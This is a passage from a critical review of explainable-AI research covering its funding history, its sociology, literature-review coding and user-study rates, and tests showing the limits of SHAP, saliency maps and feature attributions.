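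### What DARPA and other funders changed

Saphra and Wiegreffe think money helped the name "mechanistic interpretability" spread. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for this research. A training programme called MATS brought in people from outside machine learning. Established researchers therefore had good reasons to call their existing work mechanistic, since the label could help them attract funding and students.

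DARPA had earlier done something similar for "explainable AI". *X-AI*, a page by the French telecommunications company Orange, quotes two aims of DARPA's programme. The first was to develop machine learning techniques that would produce more explainable models while maintaining a high level of performance. The second was to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. An explanation that made people trust a bad system would fail the second aim, because that trust would not be appropriate.

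Sources disagree about when the programme began. *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) gives 2015, citing a 2021 retrospective on the programme by Gunning and colleagues. *The field of explainable AI* (2024), an earlier conference abstract by the same three researchers, gives 2016, as does Orange. The dates may refer to different stages, since an agency has to plan a programme before inviting proposals and funding teams.

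The DARPA programme's clearest effect was on vocabulary. Berkouk and colleagues found that terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became more common from 2016 and gradually replaced "interpretability". The programme also influenced how the field understood its past, because Mueller and colleagues wrote their long history for it.

It is harder to tell how much extra research the programme caused. Abdul and colleagues credited it with driving the surge of interest, but the spread of deep learning, the GDPR and LIME all came at about the same time. Researchers had also been holding workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning since 2014, so DARPA may have been responding to growing interest as well as creating it. A funder's retrospective can show what the funder intended and paid for, but not what researchers would have done without the money. It would help to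 compare groups that received DARPA funding with similar groups that did not.

The aims may also have influenced which problems researchers thought worth solving. A researcher who must maintain high performance and believes simple models perform worse will probably try to explain a complex model instead of replacing it. Rudin rejects that belief for many kinds of data. But DARPA's aims included users from the start, so they cannot explain why so many researchers neglected to test explanations on people. Critics have since compared the programme's results with those of earlier research on tutoring.

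### Medicine and the COVID-19 pandemic

Researchers have also credited the pandemic with speeding up work on XAI. Malinverno, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *A historical perspective of biomedical explainable AI research*, searched the medical database PubMed for papers from January 2010 to November 2022. They included work on cause and effect as well as explainability. They labelled 1,603 papers by hand and kept 1,276. By their count, 261 appeared before 1 March 2020, which they treated as the start of the outbreak, and 1,017 appeared afterwards. (These figures add up to two more than the final collection.)

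They then used a change-point model to look for a date when the number of papers per month started to follow a different pattern. In a simple version, a program fits one trend to the whole series, then tries splitting the series at each month, with separate trends before and after. A split almost always fits a little better than a single trend, so the program accepts one only if the improvement is large enough to justify the added complexity.

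Malinverno and colleagues found a change in October 2020, seven months after their date for the outbreak. They estimated that the field was about 25 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but that figure depends on how they assumed publications would have grown without the change. The date is also uncertain because, if growth is exponential, a model that fits straight lines can find a break in a curve that has steepened steadily.

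Even a reliable date would not identify the cause. The hand labels provide more direct evidence, and most of the papers do not mention the pandemic:

| Role of COVID-19 in the title or abstract | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 1,137 | About 90% |
| Source of the data | 101 | 8% |
| A reason for the research | 37 | 3% |

Malinverno and colleagues argue that studies of COVID-19 alone don't explain the increase, because so few papers used data on the disease. They suggest that the pandemic drew attention to XAI more generally, perhaps because many AI tools for COVID-19 had disappointed doctors, and researchers wanted to understand why. This is possible, but the labels give it little support. If disappointment with those tools had motivated most of the new work, more than 3 per cent of authors would probably have mentioned it, though some may have done so only in the body of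 the paper.

Causes other than COVID-19 could have produced the same pattern. Biomedical XAI grew faster than biomedical AI as a whole, so the general expansion of medical AI cannot account for all of its growth. But XAI's share was already rising, and new tools were making explanations easier to produce. The most-cited paper in the collection, published by Lundberg and colleagues in 2020, presented explanation methods for tree-based models and averaged more than 60 citations a month. Malinverno and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare trends in many other subjects to test a causal link. For now, there is reasonable evidence that growth accelerated in late 2020, but only weak evidence that COVID-19 was the reason.

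The labels are more useful for showing how medicine and computer science interact. About half of the papers (642) applied or evaluated existing methods, while 214 introduced new ones or adapted earlier ideas, so medical research mainly used XAI methods rather than developing them. Among the most-cited papers, the senior author was often an AI researcher who had expanded into biomedicine.

### Where the authors come from

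Berkouk and colleagues work at CNIL, the French data protection authority, and they studied XAI as sociologists would study any profession. They wanted to know why, after about ten years of rapid growth, researchers still had not agreed on definitions, methods or ways to evaluate explanations. They collected more than 16,000 publications from Semantic Scholar, up from the 12,000 or so in their 2024 abstract. These were the main results:

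- Literature reviews made up at least five times as large a share of XAI publications as of publications on comparable topics in computer science.
- Nearly 60 per cent of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they started working on XAI.
- Only 10 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI appeared anywhere in the XAI collection. Only one was among the authors of the 100 most-cited XAI publications.
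- Medicine produced more XAI publications than any other discipline except computer science.

At the earlier stage, they also examined a varied sample of papers and compared what each explanation method calculates, what it analyzes, and what is supposed to make its explanation correct. Two methods can give a refused loan applicant different reasons because their standards of correctness differ, even if neither contains a programming error. This is one way a field can produce many methods without settling which is best.

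Berkouk and colleagues give few details in the published article of how they obtained their figures. For example, they do not name the topics they compared with XAI, and a different choice could change the share of reviews a lot. The search terms could also affect this share, because a search for "explainable AI" could find most of the surveys and miss many of the papers that introduced methods. Still, a fivefold difference is large, and surveys are also prominent among the most-cited XAI papers in other collections.

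The career figures are also hard to interpret without comparisons. Deep learning became popular only after 2012, so many researchers already established in other areas would have had no earlier publications on it. Some XAI researchers explain tree-based models or recommender systems and do not particularly need a background in deep learning. Leading AI researchers may also be rare in every speciality. If only 10 of the top 100 work on fairness or robustness, their rarity in XAI is not unusual. The results make it likely that many influential XAI researchers came from outside the group that developed deep learning, but they do not show why.

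### Whether XAI shields AI from criticism

Berkouk and colleagues suggest that these patterns arise because XAI is a "frontier space" between the researchers who develop AI and the outside world. In their account, regulators, companies and the public demand explanations, and XAI researchers respond with new methods. This lets the developers continue their work with less direct criticism. Because the demands differ so much, XAI researchers keep producing new methods instead of agreeing on shared foundations.

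A bank, for example, might respond to complaints about its black-box model by giving every refused applicant a list of the features that counted against them. The list could satisfy a regulator even if nobody had checked that it reflected what the model computed. Berkouk and colleagues are describing what they think the field does as a whole, and they do not accuse researchers of planning it. They call the idea a hypothesis in the introduction to their series, *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (2025).

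The hypothesis combines two claims, and the evidence is stronger for the first, that outside demands have strongly influenced XAI. DARPA's aims support it, as do the many authors who give the GDPR as a reason for their work. The second claim is that XAI protects AI from criticism. A list of publications and authors contains almost no evidence about this because it does not record how critics, customers or regulators reacted to the explanations.

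Berkouk and colleagues' best evidence for their view is how researchers respond to negative results. Theorists have shown that some popular methods can, in certain cases, do no better than random guessing at identifying how an input influences a model. Berkouk and colleagues think that negative results have had much less effect on XAI than on research on algorithmic fairness, where proofs that different standards of fairness can conflict changed the questions researchers asked. If people mainly need an explanation to show to someone else, they have less reason to stop using a method that turns out to be unreliable.

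But convenience could have the same effect, because a doctor or fraud analyst can add SHAP to an existing model with little effort and may never read the theoretical papers that criticise it. Berkouk and colleagues also write that no method has "achieved consensus or sparked controversy". They are right that there is no consensus, but Rudin's attack on post-hoc explanations and the arguments over mechanistic interpretability are controversies.

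Other findings fit the hypothesis only in part. Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability papers were central to the NLP citation network, which is hard to reconcile with the field being marginal. But the most influential NLP papers mostly did not depend on them, which fits a subordinate field. Olah's group worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most advanced models, so at least some research on explanation takes place close to the core of AI. This example counts more against the claim that the field is marginal than against the claim that it acts as a shield, because a company's interpretability research could still reassure its critics.

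In slides for the talk *Le champ de l'Explainable AI*, Berkouk (2022) listed two other hypotheses about why explanation became a technical task. One draws on the sociologist Andrew Abbott's idea that divisions between disciplines reappear within each discipline. On this view, computer scientists might develop their own specialists in explanation instead of handing the problem to philosophers or psychologists. The other is that companies have an economic interest in technical explanations and that regulators gradually adopt the companies' way of thinking, a process scholars call cultural capture.

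Abbott's idea can account for the separate communities in Abdul and colleagues' map without assuming that anyone benefits from them. Cultural capture is closer to the shield hypothesis, but it predicts more specifically that regulators' standards for explanations will increasingly resemble what companies already find easy to provide. Researchers could test this by comparing successive drafts of guidance with companies' submissions. To test the shield hypothesis, they could check whether regulators ask fewer questions about a system once its owner supplies explanations, and whether any drop depends on how faithful those explanations are.

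## Reviews that code what explainability papers contain

Literature reviews make up an unusually large share of XAI publications. In some, the reviewers record whether each paper proposes a new method and whether anyone tested its explanations on people. These records are better evidence about progress than citation counts, but the percentages of papers in each category depend heavily on which papers the reviewers include.

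### From a search to a percentage

A review of user studies in medicine by Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, shows the usual stages. In May 2024 the team searched five databases for papers that combined terms for explainable AI with terms such as "user", "experiment" and "evaluation". They found 13,860 records, or 8,226 without duplicates, and then narrowed these down:

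1. They read titles and abstracts and kept 1,346 papers that seemed to test explanations from a real AI system on people.
2. They skimmed the full texts and kept 274 papers about healthcare.
3. They read these more closely and rejected 192. Of those, 84 had no user study after all, 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, 19 used a person pretending to be the AI, and 18 tested people without relevant knowledge. The rest had other faults, such as missing details. This left 82.

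Each rule affects what the result can show. For example, the rule against simulated AI would exclude Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors, which is some of the best evidence from the early period.

The reviewers then fill in a coding sheet, a fixed list of questions about each paper. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recorded the type of data, the explanation method, the participants' knowledge and what the study measured. They classified each measurement by what it measured rather than by its name in the paper. Otherwise, two studies that measured the same thing under different names would seem to have measured different things.

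Coders also have to agree with one another, and the plain percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two people check 100 papers for user studies, and each answers yes for ten of them at random. On average they will both say yes to one paper and both say no to 81, so they will agree on 82 without having read anything. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

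If the coders agreed on 88 papers, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is poor. Four members of the healthcare team screened papers together until their Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two people, was above 0.8. One of them then screened the remaining titles and abstracts alone.

The 82 studies in the final sample are 30 per cent of the 274 healthcare papers and 1 per cent of the 8,226 records. Neither percentage is the share of medical XAI papers that test explanations on people, because the search favoured papers that mentioned users or evaluation.

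### 617 papers from machine learning conferences

The largest recent coding exercise used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to code the papers. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, wanted evidence for their argument that the field should spend less effort on new methods and more on foundations. They searched the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for papers whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or a related noun. The model judged whether each paper was mainly about explaining machine learning models, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 that passed.

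On average, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11 per cent gave a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. The text describes the papers as coming from 2023 and 2024, but the detailed results also cover ICLR 2025. They allow a comparison of each conference with its next edition:

| Share of papers that claim to... | NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | ICML, 2023 to 2024 | ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | Average |
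|---|---|---|---|---|
| propose a new method as the main contribution | 75% to 80% | 76% to 75% | 75% to 80% | 77% |
| give a formal mathematical definition | 7% to 7% | 16% to 10% | 14% to 11% | 11% |
| test whether explanations are faithful | 49% to 52% | 58% to 53% | 63% to 61% | 56% |
| run a user study | 11% to 11% | 11% to 9% | 11% to 11% | 11% |
| study mechanistic interpretability | 18% to 23% | 8% to 17% | 20% to 30% | 19% |

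The topics changed quickly, with mechanistic interpretability gaining ground at all three conferences, but the way researchers evaluated their work hardly changed at all.

The averages give each conference equal weight, although, judging from the fractions, ICML 2023 contributed only about 38 papers and ICLR 2025 about 163. Pooling all the papers would lower the figure for definitions to about 10 per cent and barely change the figure for new methods, so the weighting makes little difference.

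The accuracy of the labels is a bigger concern. Moshkovitz and colleagues picked 25 paper-question pairs at random, answered them by hand, and agreed with the model on 22 (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. Many of the questions also have the same answer for most papers, so someone who read none of the papers but always gave the more common answer to each question would match the model about 78 per cent of the time.

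Errors distort the figures for rare answers the most. If the model wrongly recorded a user study in 5 per cent of the papers without one, more than two-fifths of the user studies it recorded would not exist. The finding that 77 per cent of papers propose new methods is much less affected by errors, because most papers would still propose them even if the true figure were ten points lower.

The wording of the questions also matters. The model recorded what authors claimed, so a weak test of faithfulness counted the same as a strong one. The question about definitions asked for a mathematical one, so a careful definition in ordinary language did not count. That requirement suits machine learning, where researchers can prove whether a method meets a formal definition, but it would miss Swartout's distinction between a trace and a justification. The selection rule also counted a paper as interpretability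 research simply because its authors called it that, as Srinivas (2026) admits in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*.

About half of the papers were presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes. The post-hoc methods LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM dominate the citations, but citations may reflect what people use more than what machine learning researchers now work on. The model may also have applied the phrase "interpretable by construction" more broadly than Rudin would.

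As a further check, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions of papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language processing. User studies appeared in 19 per cent of the CVPR papers and 20 per cent of the ACL papers, nearly twice the share at the machine learning conferences. The team reports finding 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, but the fractions fit totals of 26 and 56 much better. If those were the real totals, there were five user studies at CVPR and 11 at ACL, too few to rank the conferences.

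### What practitioners reported

Counting papers cannot show whether anyone uses the methods, so Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people who had worked with explanations. They based their main results on the 34 who had used post-hoc methods and left out the nine who had used only interpretable models. Most of the 34 worked at universities.

Feature attribution was by far the most common choice, used by 24 of the 34 respondents, although only 18 per cent of the conference papers were about it. Those who used it named 16 different techniques. Respondents chose a method mainly because it was easy to implement or well documented (18 people) or because it was popular (16). Only ten mentioned rigorous research behind the method.

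Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and only four had run a user study. Yet 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, and just one said they had not helped at all.

These answers are compatible, because a developer can find a real bug with an attribution method without knowing how accurate its scores are in general. But people can feel helped by an explanation that misleads them, and respondents who could not check their explanations would have had trouble telling the difference. People who like explanation methods were probably more willing to answer, too. All nine respondents who had used only interpretable models reported moderate or significant help, which favors Rudin's side, but nine volunteers are a very small sample.

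### How many papers test explanations on people

Estimates of how often researchers test explanations on people range from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues examined more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few heat maps that looked sensible.

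Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They collected 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability and found 253 that also used terms suggesting an evaluation with people. They inspected these and found that 128 included some kind of human study.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) examines how researchers design user studies. The team searched five years of papers from nine conferences in AI and human-computer interaction for those with at least one keyword about explanation and one about user studies. All 97 selected papers tested explanations on people because the selection criteria required it.

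*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) found that 11 of the 165 articles and conference papers in its search results reported the methods and results of experiments with people.

| Review | Papers with human studies | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 128 | 18,254 papers with explainability keywords | 0.7% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 11 | 165 search results | 7% |
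| Moshkovitz and colleagues | About 66 | About 614 papers at three machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | About one in five | More than 300 papers introducing a method | 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 128 | 253 papers with terms suggesting human involvement | 51% |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 190 | 274 healthcare papers already screened for user studies | 69% |
| Rong and colleagues | 97 | 97 papers selected for having a user study | 100% |

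Suh and colleagues appear twice, with the same 128 studies but different denominators. The larger denominator includes surveys, theory and papers that apply SHAP to a new dataset, and many of these make no claim that would need a user study. The search for human involvement also relied on authors' wording, so it could have missed some studies. The 0.7 per cent figure fairly describes how rarely papers that use the word "explainable" report a test on people, but it is a poor estimate of how often inventors of explanation methods test them on people. Nauta and colleagues chose a better denominator for that estimate.

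Hoffman and colleagues' search results likewise included reviews and opinion pieces. Only 33 of the 165 articles described developing a system and showed explanations it had generated. If all 11 experiments were in those 33 articles, the share with experiments would be a third instead of 7 per cent.

Denominators can also change when other authors repeat a percentage. Rong and colleagues write that about 20 per cent of "XAI evaluation projects" involve human subjects. The number seems to come from Nauta and colleagues, whose denominator was papers that introduced methods, including those with no real evaluation.

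### What the user studies measured

A user study does not necessarily test whether participants understood the model. Of the 97 papers Rong and colleagues reviewed, 31 measured trust, 22 measured whether participants felt they understood the model, and 25 tested their understanding with a task. In one such task, participants see an input and predict the model's output, much as the data scientists did in the FICO challenge. Only 20 papers measured how well people and AI performed together. Some papers measured several of these. Counting felt understanding separately is important because people's sense of understanding a model often does not match how well they can predict its output.

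The studies also cited little research on human cognition compared with research on algorithms. This is some evidence that even the researchers who took users most seriously built little on earlier work, although psychology is not the same as the early work on expert systems.

Rong and colleagues found studies with as few as five participants, all radiologists, and as many as 1,250. The healthcare studies had 34.5 participants on average, but 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. A study that small can detect only large effects. Experts are hard to recruit, so researchers often have to choose between a few doctors who resemble the real users and hundreds of people online who do not.

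In 75 of the 82 healthcare studies, participants had formal medical training, while only three examined how people with a particular health condition responded to the explanations. Researchers have rarely asked either patients or refused loan applicants what they understand, though both have to live with the decisions.

### Thirty-four systems on a seven-level scale

Hoffman and colleagues also graded explanations by how much they help a user work out how the system behaves. They developed their scale for DARPA's XAI programme and then applied it to 34 systems described in 33 articles. The table adapts the levels to the case of a refused loan applicant. The counts come from adding up the scores they list for each system. The last column is a rough comparison with systems from the 1970s and 1980s, which Hoffman and colleagues did not grade.

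| Level | What the applicant might see | Systems | Early counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | Her risk estimate counted most against her | 9 | MYCIN could list the findings behind a conclusion |
| 2. Instances of success | Similar applicants whom the model judged correctly | 3 | GUIDON taught with cases that MYCIN had solved |
| 3. Instances of failure | Similar applicants whom it judged wrongly | 2 | No clear example |
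| 4. AI reasoning | The rule that led to refusal | 6 | MYCIN's WHY and HOW |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it misjudged those other applicants | 0 | MYCIN could say why a rule had failed, but not why its advice was wrong |
| 6. Exploration | What would happen if her income were higher | 12 | MYCIN could say why it had ruled out an alternative |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A chance to correct the system, which then improves its model and explanations | 2 | GUIDON modelled the student, and Moore and Swartout's program tried again after "Huh?" |

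Each system received the highest level that any part of its explanation reached. One Level 4 system could produce the rule that a good loan application needs at least 23 satisfactory past accounts, a risk estimate of at least 70 and less than 63 per cent of the available credit in use. An applicant with an estimate of 60 who has used 80 per cent of her credit can see that she fails two of the three conditions. With a Level 1 explanation, she would learn only that those two features mattered.

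MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, would have reached Level 4 with its rule traces alone, so by this measure it offered users more than 14 of the 34 newer systems did. Its answers about organisms it had ruled out might have earned it Level 6, which includes questions about why a system chose one thing over another.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer systems, because a neural network has no written rules to display. A higher level also doesn't mean that an explanation is more faithful to the model. A system that lets an applicant change her income on the screen scores 6 even if its answers are wrong, while a heat map that correctly shows what the model used scores 1.

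The scale favours older ideas. Hoffman and Mueller, two of its creators, also worked on the long history of explanation for DARPA, and they drew on research on tutoring systems when designing the scale. They write that at Level 7 an explanation system is no longer distinct from a tutor, so early tutoring programs are bound to score well. That is reasonable if the aim is to help people learn how a system works, but someone who needs to check a single decision quickly may prefer Level 4.

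The scoring was also difficult. Two raters agreed on only about half of the systems at first, and on 70 per cent after discussion. When a third rater joined, agreement between pairs ranged from 70 to 87 per cent, then rose to 100 per cent after more discussion and changes to the definitions. Agreement reached this way doesn't show that new raters would agree on new systems. The totals are also uncertain, because the conclusion gives 11 reports at Levels 6 and 7, while the individual scores put 14 systems from 13 reports there.

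### Reviews of measures and reviews of reviews

Most evaluation does not involve people. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected measures that a computer can calculate, such as how closely an explanation agrees with the model or how much it changes when the input changes slightly. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

These measures exist partly because people cannot reliably judge an explanation by looking at it. If a heat map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, a viewer cannot tell whether it has correctly exposed a model that relied on the grass or is wrong about a model that relied on the dog. A heat map that highlights the dog is no more reliable, because a bad explanation method can produce a sensible-looking heat map for a bad model.

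The large number of measures shows that researchers take evaluation more seriously than when a few attractive examples were enough, but they have not agreed on which measures to use. Dembinsky and colleagues list 30 earlier reviews, 23 of which focused on evaluation, and still describe the field as lacking standard procedures. With so many measures available, the inventor of a method can choose one on which it does well. Nauta and colleagues had earlier sorted evaluation methods into 28 groups, compared with Dembinsky and colleagues' 41, but the two teams grouped them differently, so the increase does not mean that researchers invented 13 new kinds.

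*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 40 systematic reviews from a search covering publications from 1992 to 2023. The review started with 230 articles, removed 33 duplicates, and rejected 146 on title and abstract and 11 for quality. Its grids cross 12 kinds of explanation, such as heat maps and decision trees, with characteristics such as the type of data or model. A cell contains a reference if at least one review mentioned that combination. Fourteen feasible combinations had no reference, and the paper suggests these as topics for research.

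An empty cell may only mean that no reviewer had written about the work yet. The grid marks heat maps for tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) as unexplored, but the authors found a paper on them while their article was under review. A filled cell is even less informative, because it looks the same whether it represents one paper or a thousand. The grids can show how widely researchers have spread their methods, but not whether any of the methods work.

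The tertiary review also shows how much history reviewers can miss when they rely on other reviews. It describes XAI as a field roughly six years old and names a 2018 survey as the first systematic review of methods for explaining black boxes. Its search terms and its requirement for systematic reviews excluded the 1990s, even though no date limit did.

### Whether evaluation has improved

Evaluation without human participants has probably improved. A third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues examined offered only anecdotal evidence, whereas more than half of the 2023 to 2025 papers in the other review claimed to test faithfulness. The two reviews covered different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much evaluation has changed, but researchers now have many more ways to test an explanation and often use at least one.

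There is no good evidence that user studies have become a larger part of the field. In the most reliable comparison, between successive years of the same conference, the share of papers with user studies stayed almost flat. Across the reviews, that share appears to fall from one in five in 2014–2020 to about one in nine in 2023–2025, but these figures cover different conferences and kinds of paper. The higher shares at CVPR and ACL suggest that the choice of conference alone could account for much of the gap.

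The number of user studies has grown. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues set no limit on publication dates, and 80 of the 82 studies they reviewed appeared in 2019 or later. But XAI as a whole was also growing rapidly, and their search terms favoured recent vocabulary.

Hoffman and colleagues see progress in the explanations that systems offer. Early in DARPA's programme, five of its 11 systems gave only Level 1 explanations, compared with nine of the 34 they graded later. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it compares funded projects at an early stage with published systems.

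A fair test would apply one coding sheet to random samples of papers from each decade, with search terms that also find work on expert systems and rule extraction. Early papers might not score well, because most of the reports on MYCIN, GUIDON and XPLAIN would not meet the criterion for user studies, and most recent papers don't meet it either.

Even that exercise would leave out much of what matters. A coder who ticks "user study" gives the same mark to a trial with three doctors as to one with hundreds, whether or not the explanation helped people. A tick for "new method" doesn't show whether the idea is original or repeats one from 1985. To find out, the coder would have to know the older work and compare the two methods directly.

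## Tests of whether newer methods explain better

Inventors can pick tests that suit their own methods, so the more informative results come from researchers who ran the same test on many methods, proved what a whole family of methods can do, or pooled results from experiments on people.

### One prediction, two Shapley explanations

SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orderings, using a formula by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The score of feature *i* is:

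φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest take theirs from a reference input. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*, and the second is the change in the model's output from adding *i* to S.

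Suppose a bank's model multiplies two features, f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with low debt and x₂ is 1 for one with a steady job. An applicant with both has the input (1,1) and gets an output of 1, which means approval. The scores depend on whom the bank compares her with:

| Features with the applicant's values | Output with reference (0,0) | Output with reference (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
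| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Steady job only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features have two possible orderings, each with a weight of ½. For the reference (0,0), low debt changes nothing if it comes first and adds 1 if it comes second, so it scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. The steady job also scores 0.5. For the reference (0,1), low debt adds 1 in either order and scores 1, while the job scores 0.

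Both explanations are correct, and they differ because they compare the applicant with different people. One compares her with someone who has neither advantage and gives her job and her low debt equal credit for her approval. The other compares her with someone who has a steady job and high debt, so it gives all the credit to her low debt. But an applicant who sees a score of 0 for her job could easily conclude that it doesn't matter, when losing it would change the output from 1 to 0.

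In practice, SHAP usually averages over many reference customers. If half of them were (0,0) and half (0,1), the scores would be 0.75 and 0.25. A bank could change an applicant's explanation by choosing different reference customers, without changing the model. A Shapley score can be faithful only to a stated comparison, so an applicant who sees the score without the comparison cannot interpret it.

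### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing, but a program that merely traces outlines would highlight the bird too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared popular heat maps with the output of such an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, and some looked strikingly similar. They then ran two tests:

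1. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and drew a new heat map at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not depend on what it had learned.
2. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. On new images it did no better than guessing. If its heat maps resembled those of a properly trained network, they could not be explaining the link between images and labels.

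Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Plain gradients measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. In its map, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling, so someone judging the map by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down almost at once.

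These tests helped researchers detect unfaithful explanations. They did much less to show that any method is faithful, because a method could pass by producing a different wrong map for each network.

Failing the first test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images as well as the method. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one model learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Researchers still do not know the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so neither version of the test can measure how close a method comes to it.

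### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

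The interviewees did not mind that the scores themselves differed, since 24 of them thought that scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Two of them are easy to illustrate with the top three features from two imaginary explanations of one refusal:

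| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk estimate | Credit use |
| 2 | Credit use | Risk estimate |
| 3 | Length of credit history | Number of accounts |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear on both lists, here two out of three. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position on both lists, so here it is zero.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to eight kinds of model on four datasets, and the methods often disagreed. They also showed 24 data scientists conflicting pairs of explanations and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

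The samples were small, and disagreement alone cannot show which explanation is wrong. Both may be right about different things, as with the two reference customers. The results still count against the methods' usefulness, because people who apply them for a living had no good way to choose between them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training the model so that explanation methods agree more, instead of changing the methods. Developers can choose how much weight agreement gets in training. This could reduce the number of contradictory explanations a bank receives, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The paper leaves open whether such explanations reveal how a model works, so I would not count it as a gain in faithfulness.

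### What attribution scores cannot reveal

A refused applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. People commonly read this off an attribution score, taking a positive score to mean that more would be better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has four conditions:

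- The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the reference inputs.
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
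- The range of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the model does near this input, the range must include models that do the same there and different things further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as income increases. Specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case over all possible models. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the two can't add up to more than 1, however the scores are read. A coin toss already reaches that limit, with 0.5 for each.

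The reason is clear in models with a single feature, such as income. If the reference value is 0 and an applicant's value is 1, the models f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both give 0 at the reference and 1 for the applicant, so completeness forces income's score to be 1 in both. But at x = 1 the first model is rising and the second is falling, so a little more income would help the applicant under the first and hurt her under the second, even though her explanation is the same.

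Bilodeau and colleagues checked in two ways whether the worst case is rare. For a very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the feature mattered at all near a given input.

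The theorem does not apply to LIME or plain gradients, and on some of the tabular datasets they did much better than guessing. This gives some support to Ribeiro and colleagues' aim of matching the model only near one case. On images, though, no method did much better than chance, and nobody could have predicted which method would work on which dataset.

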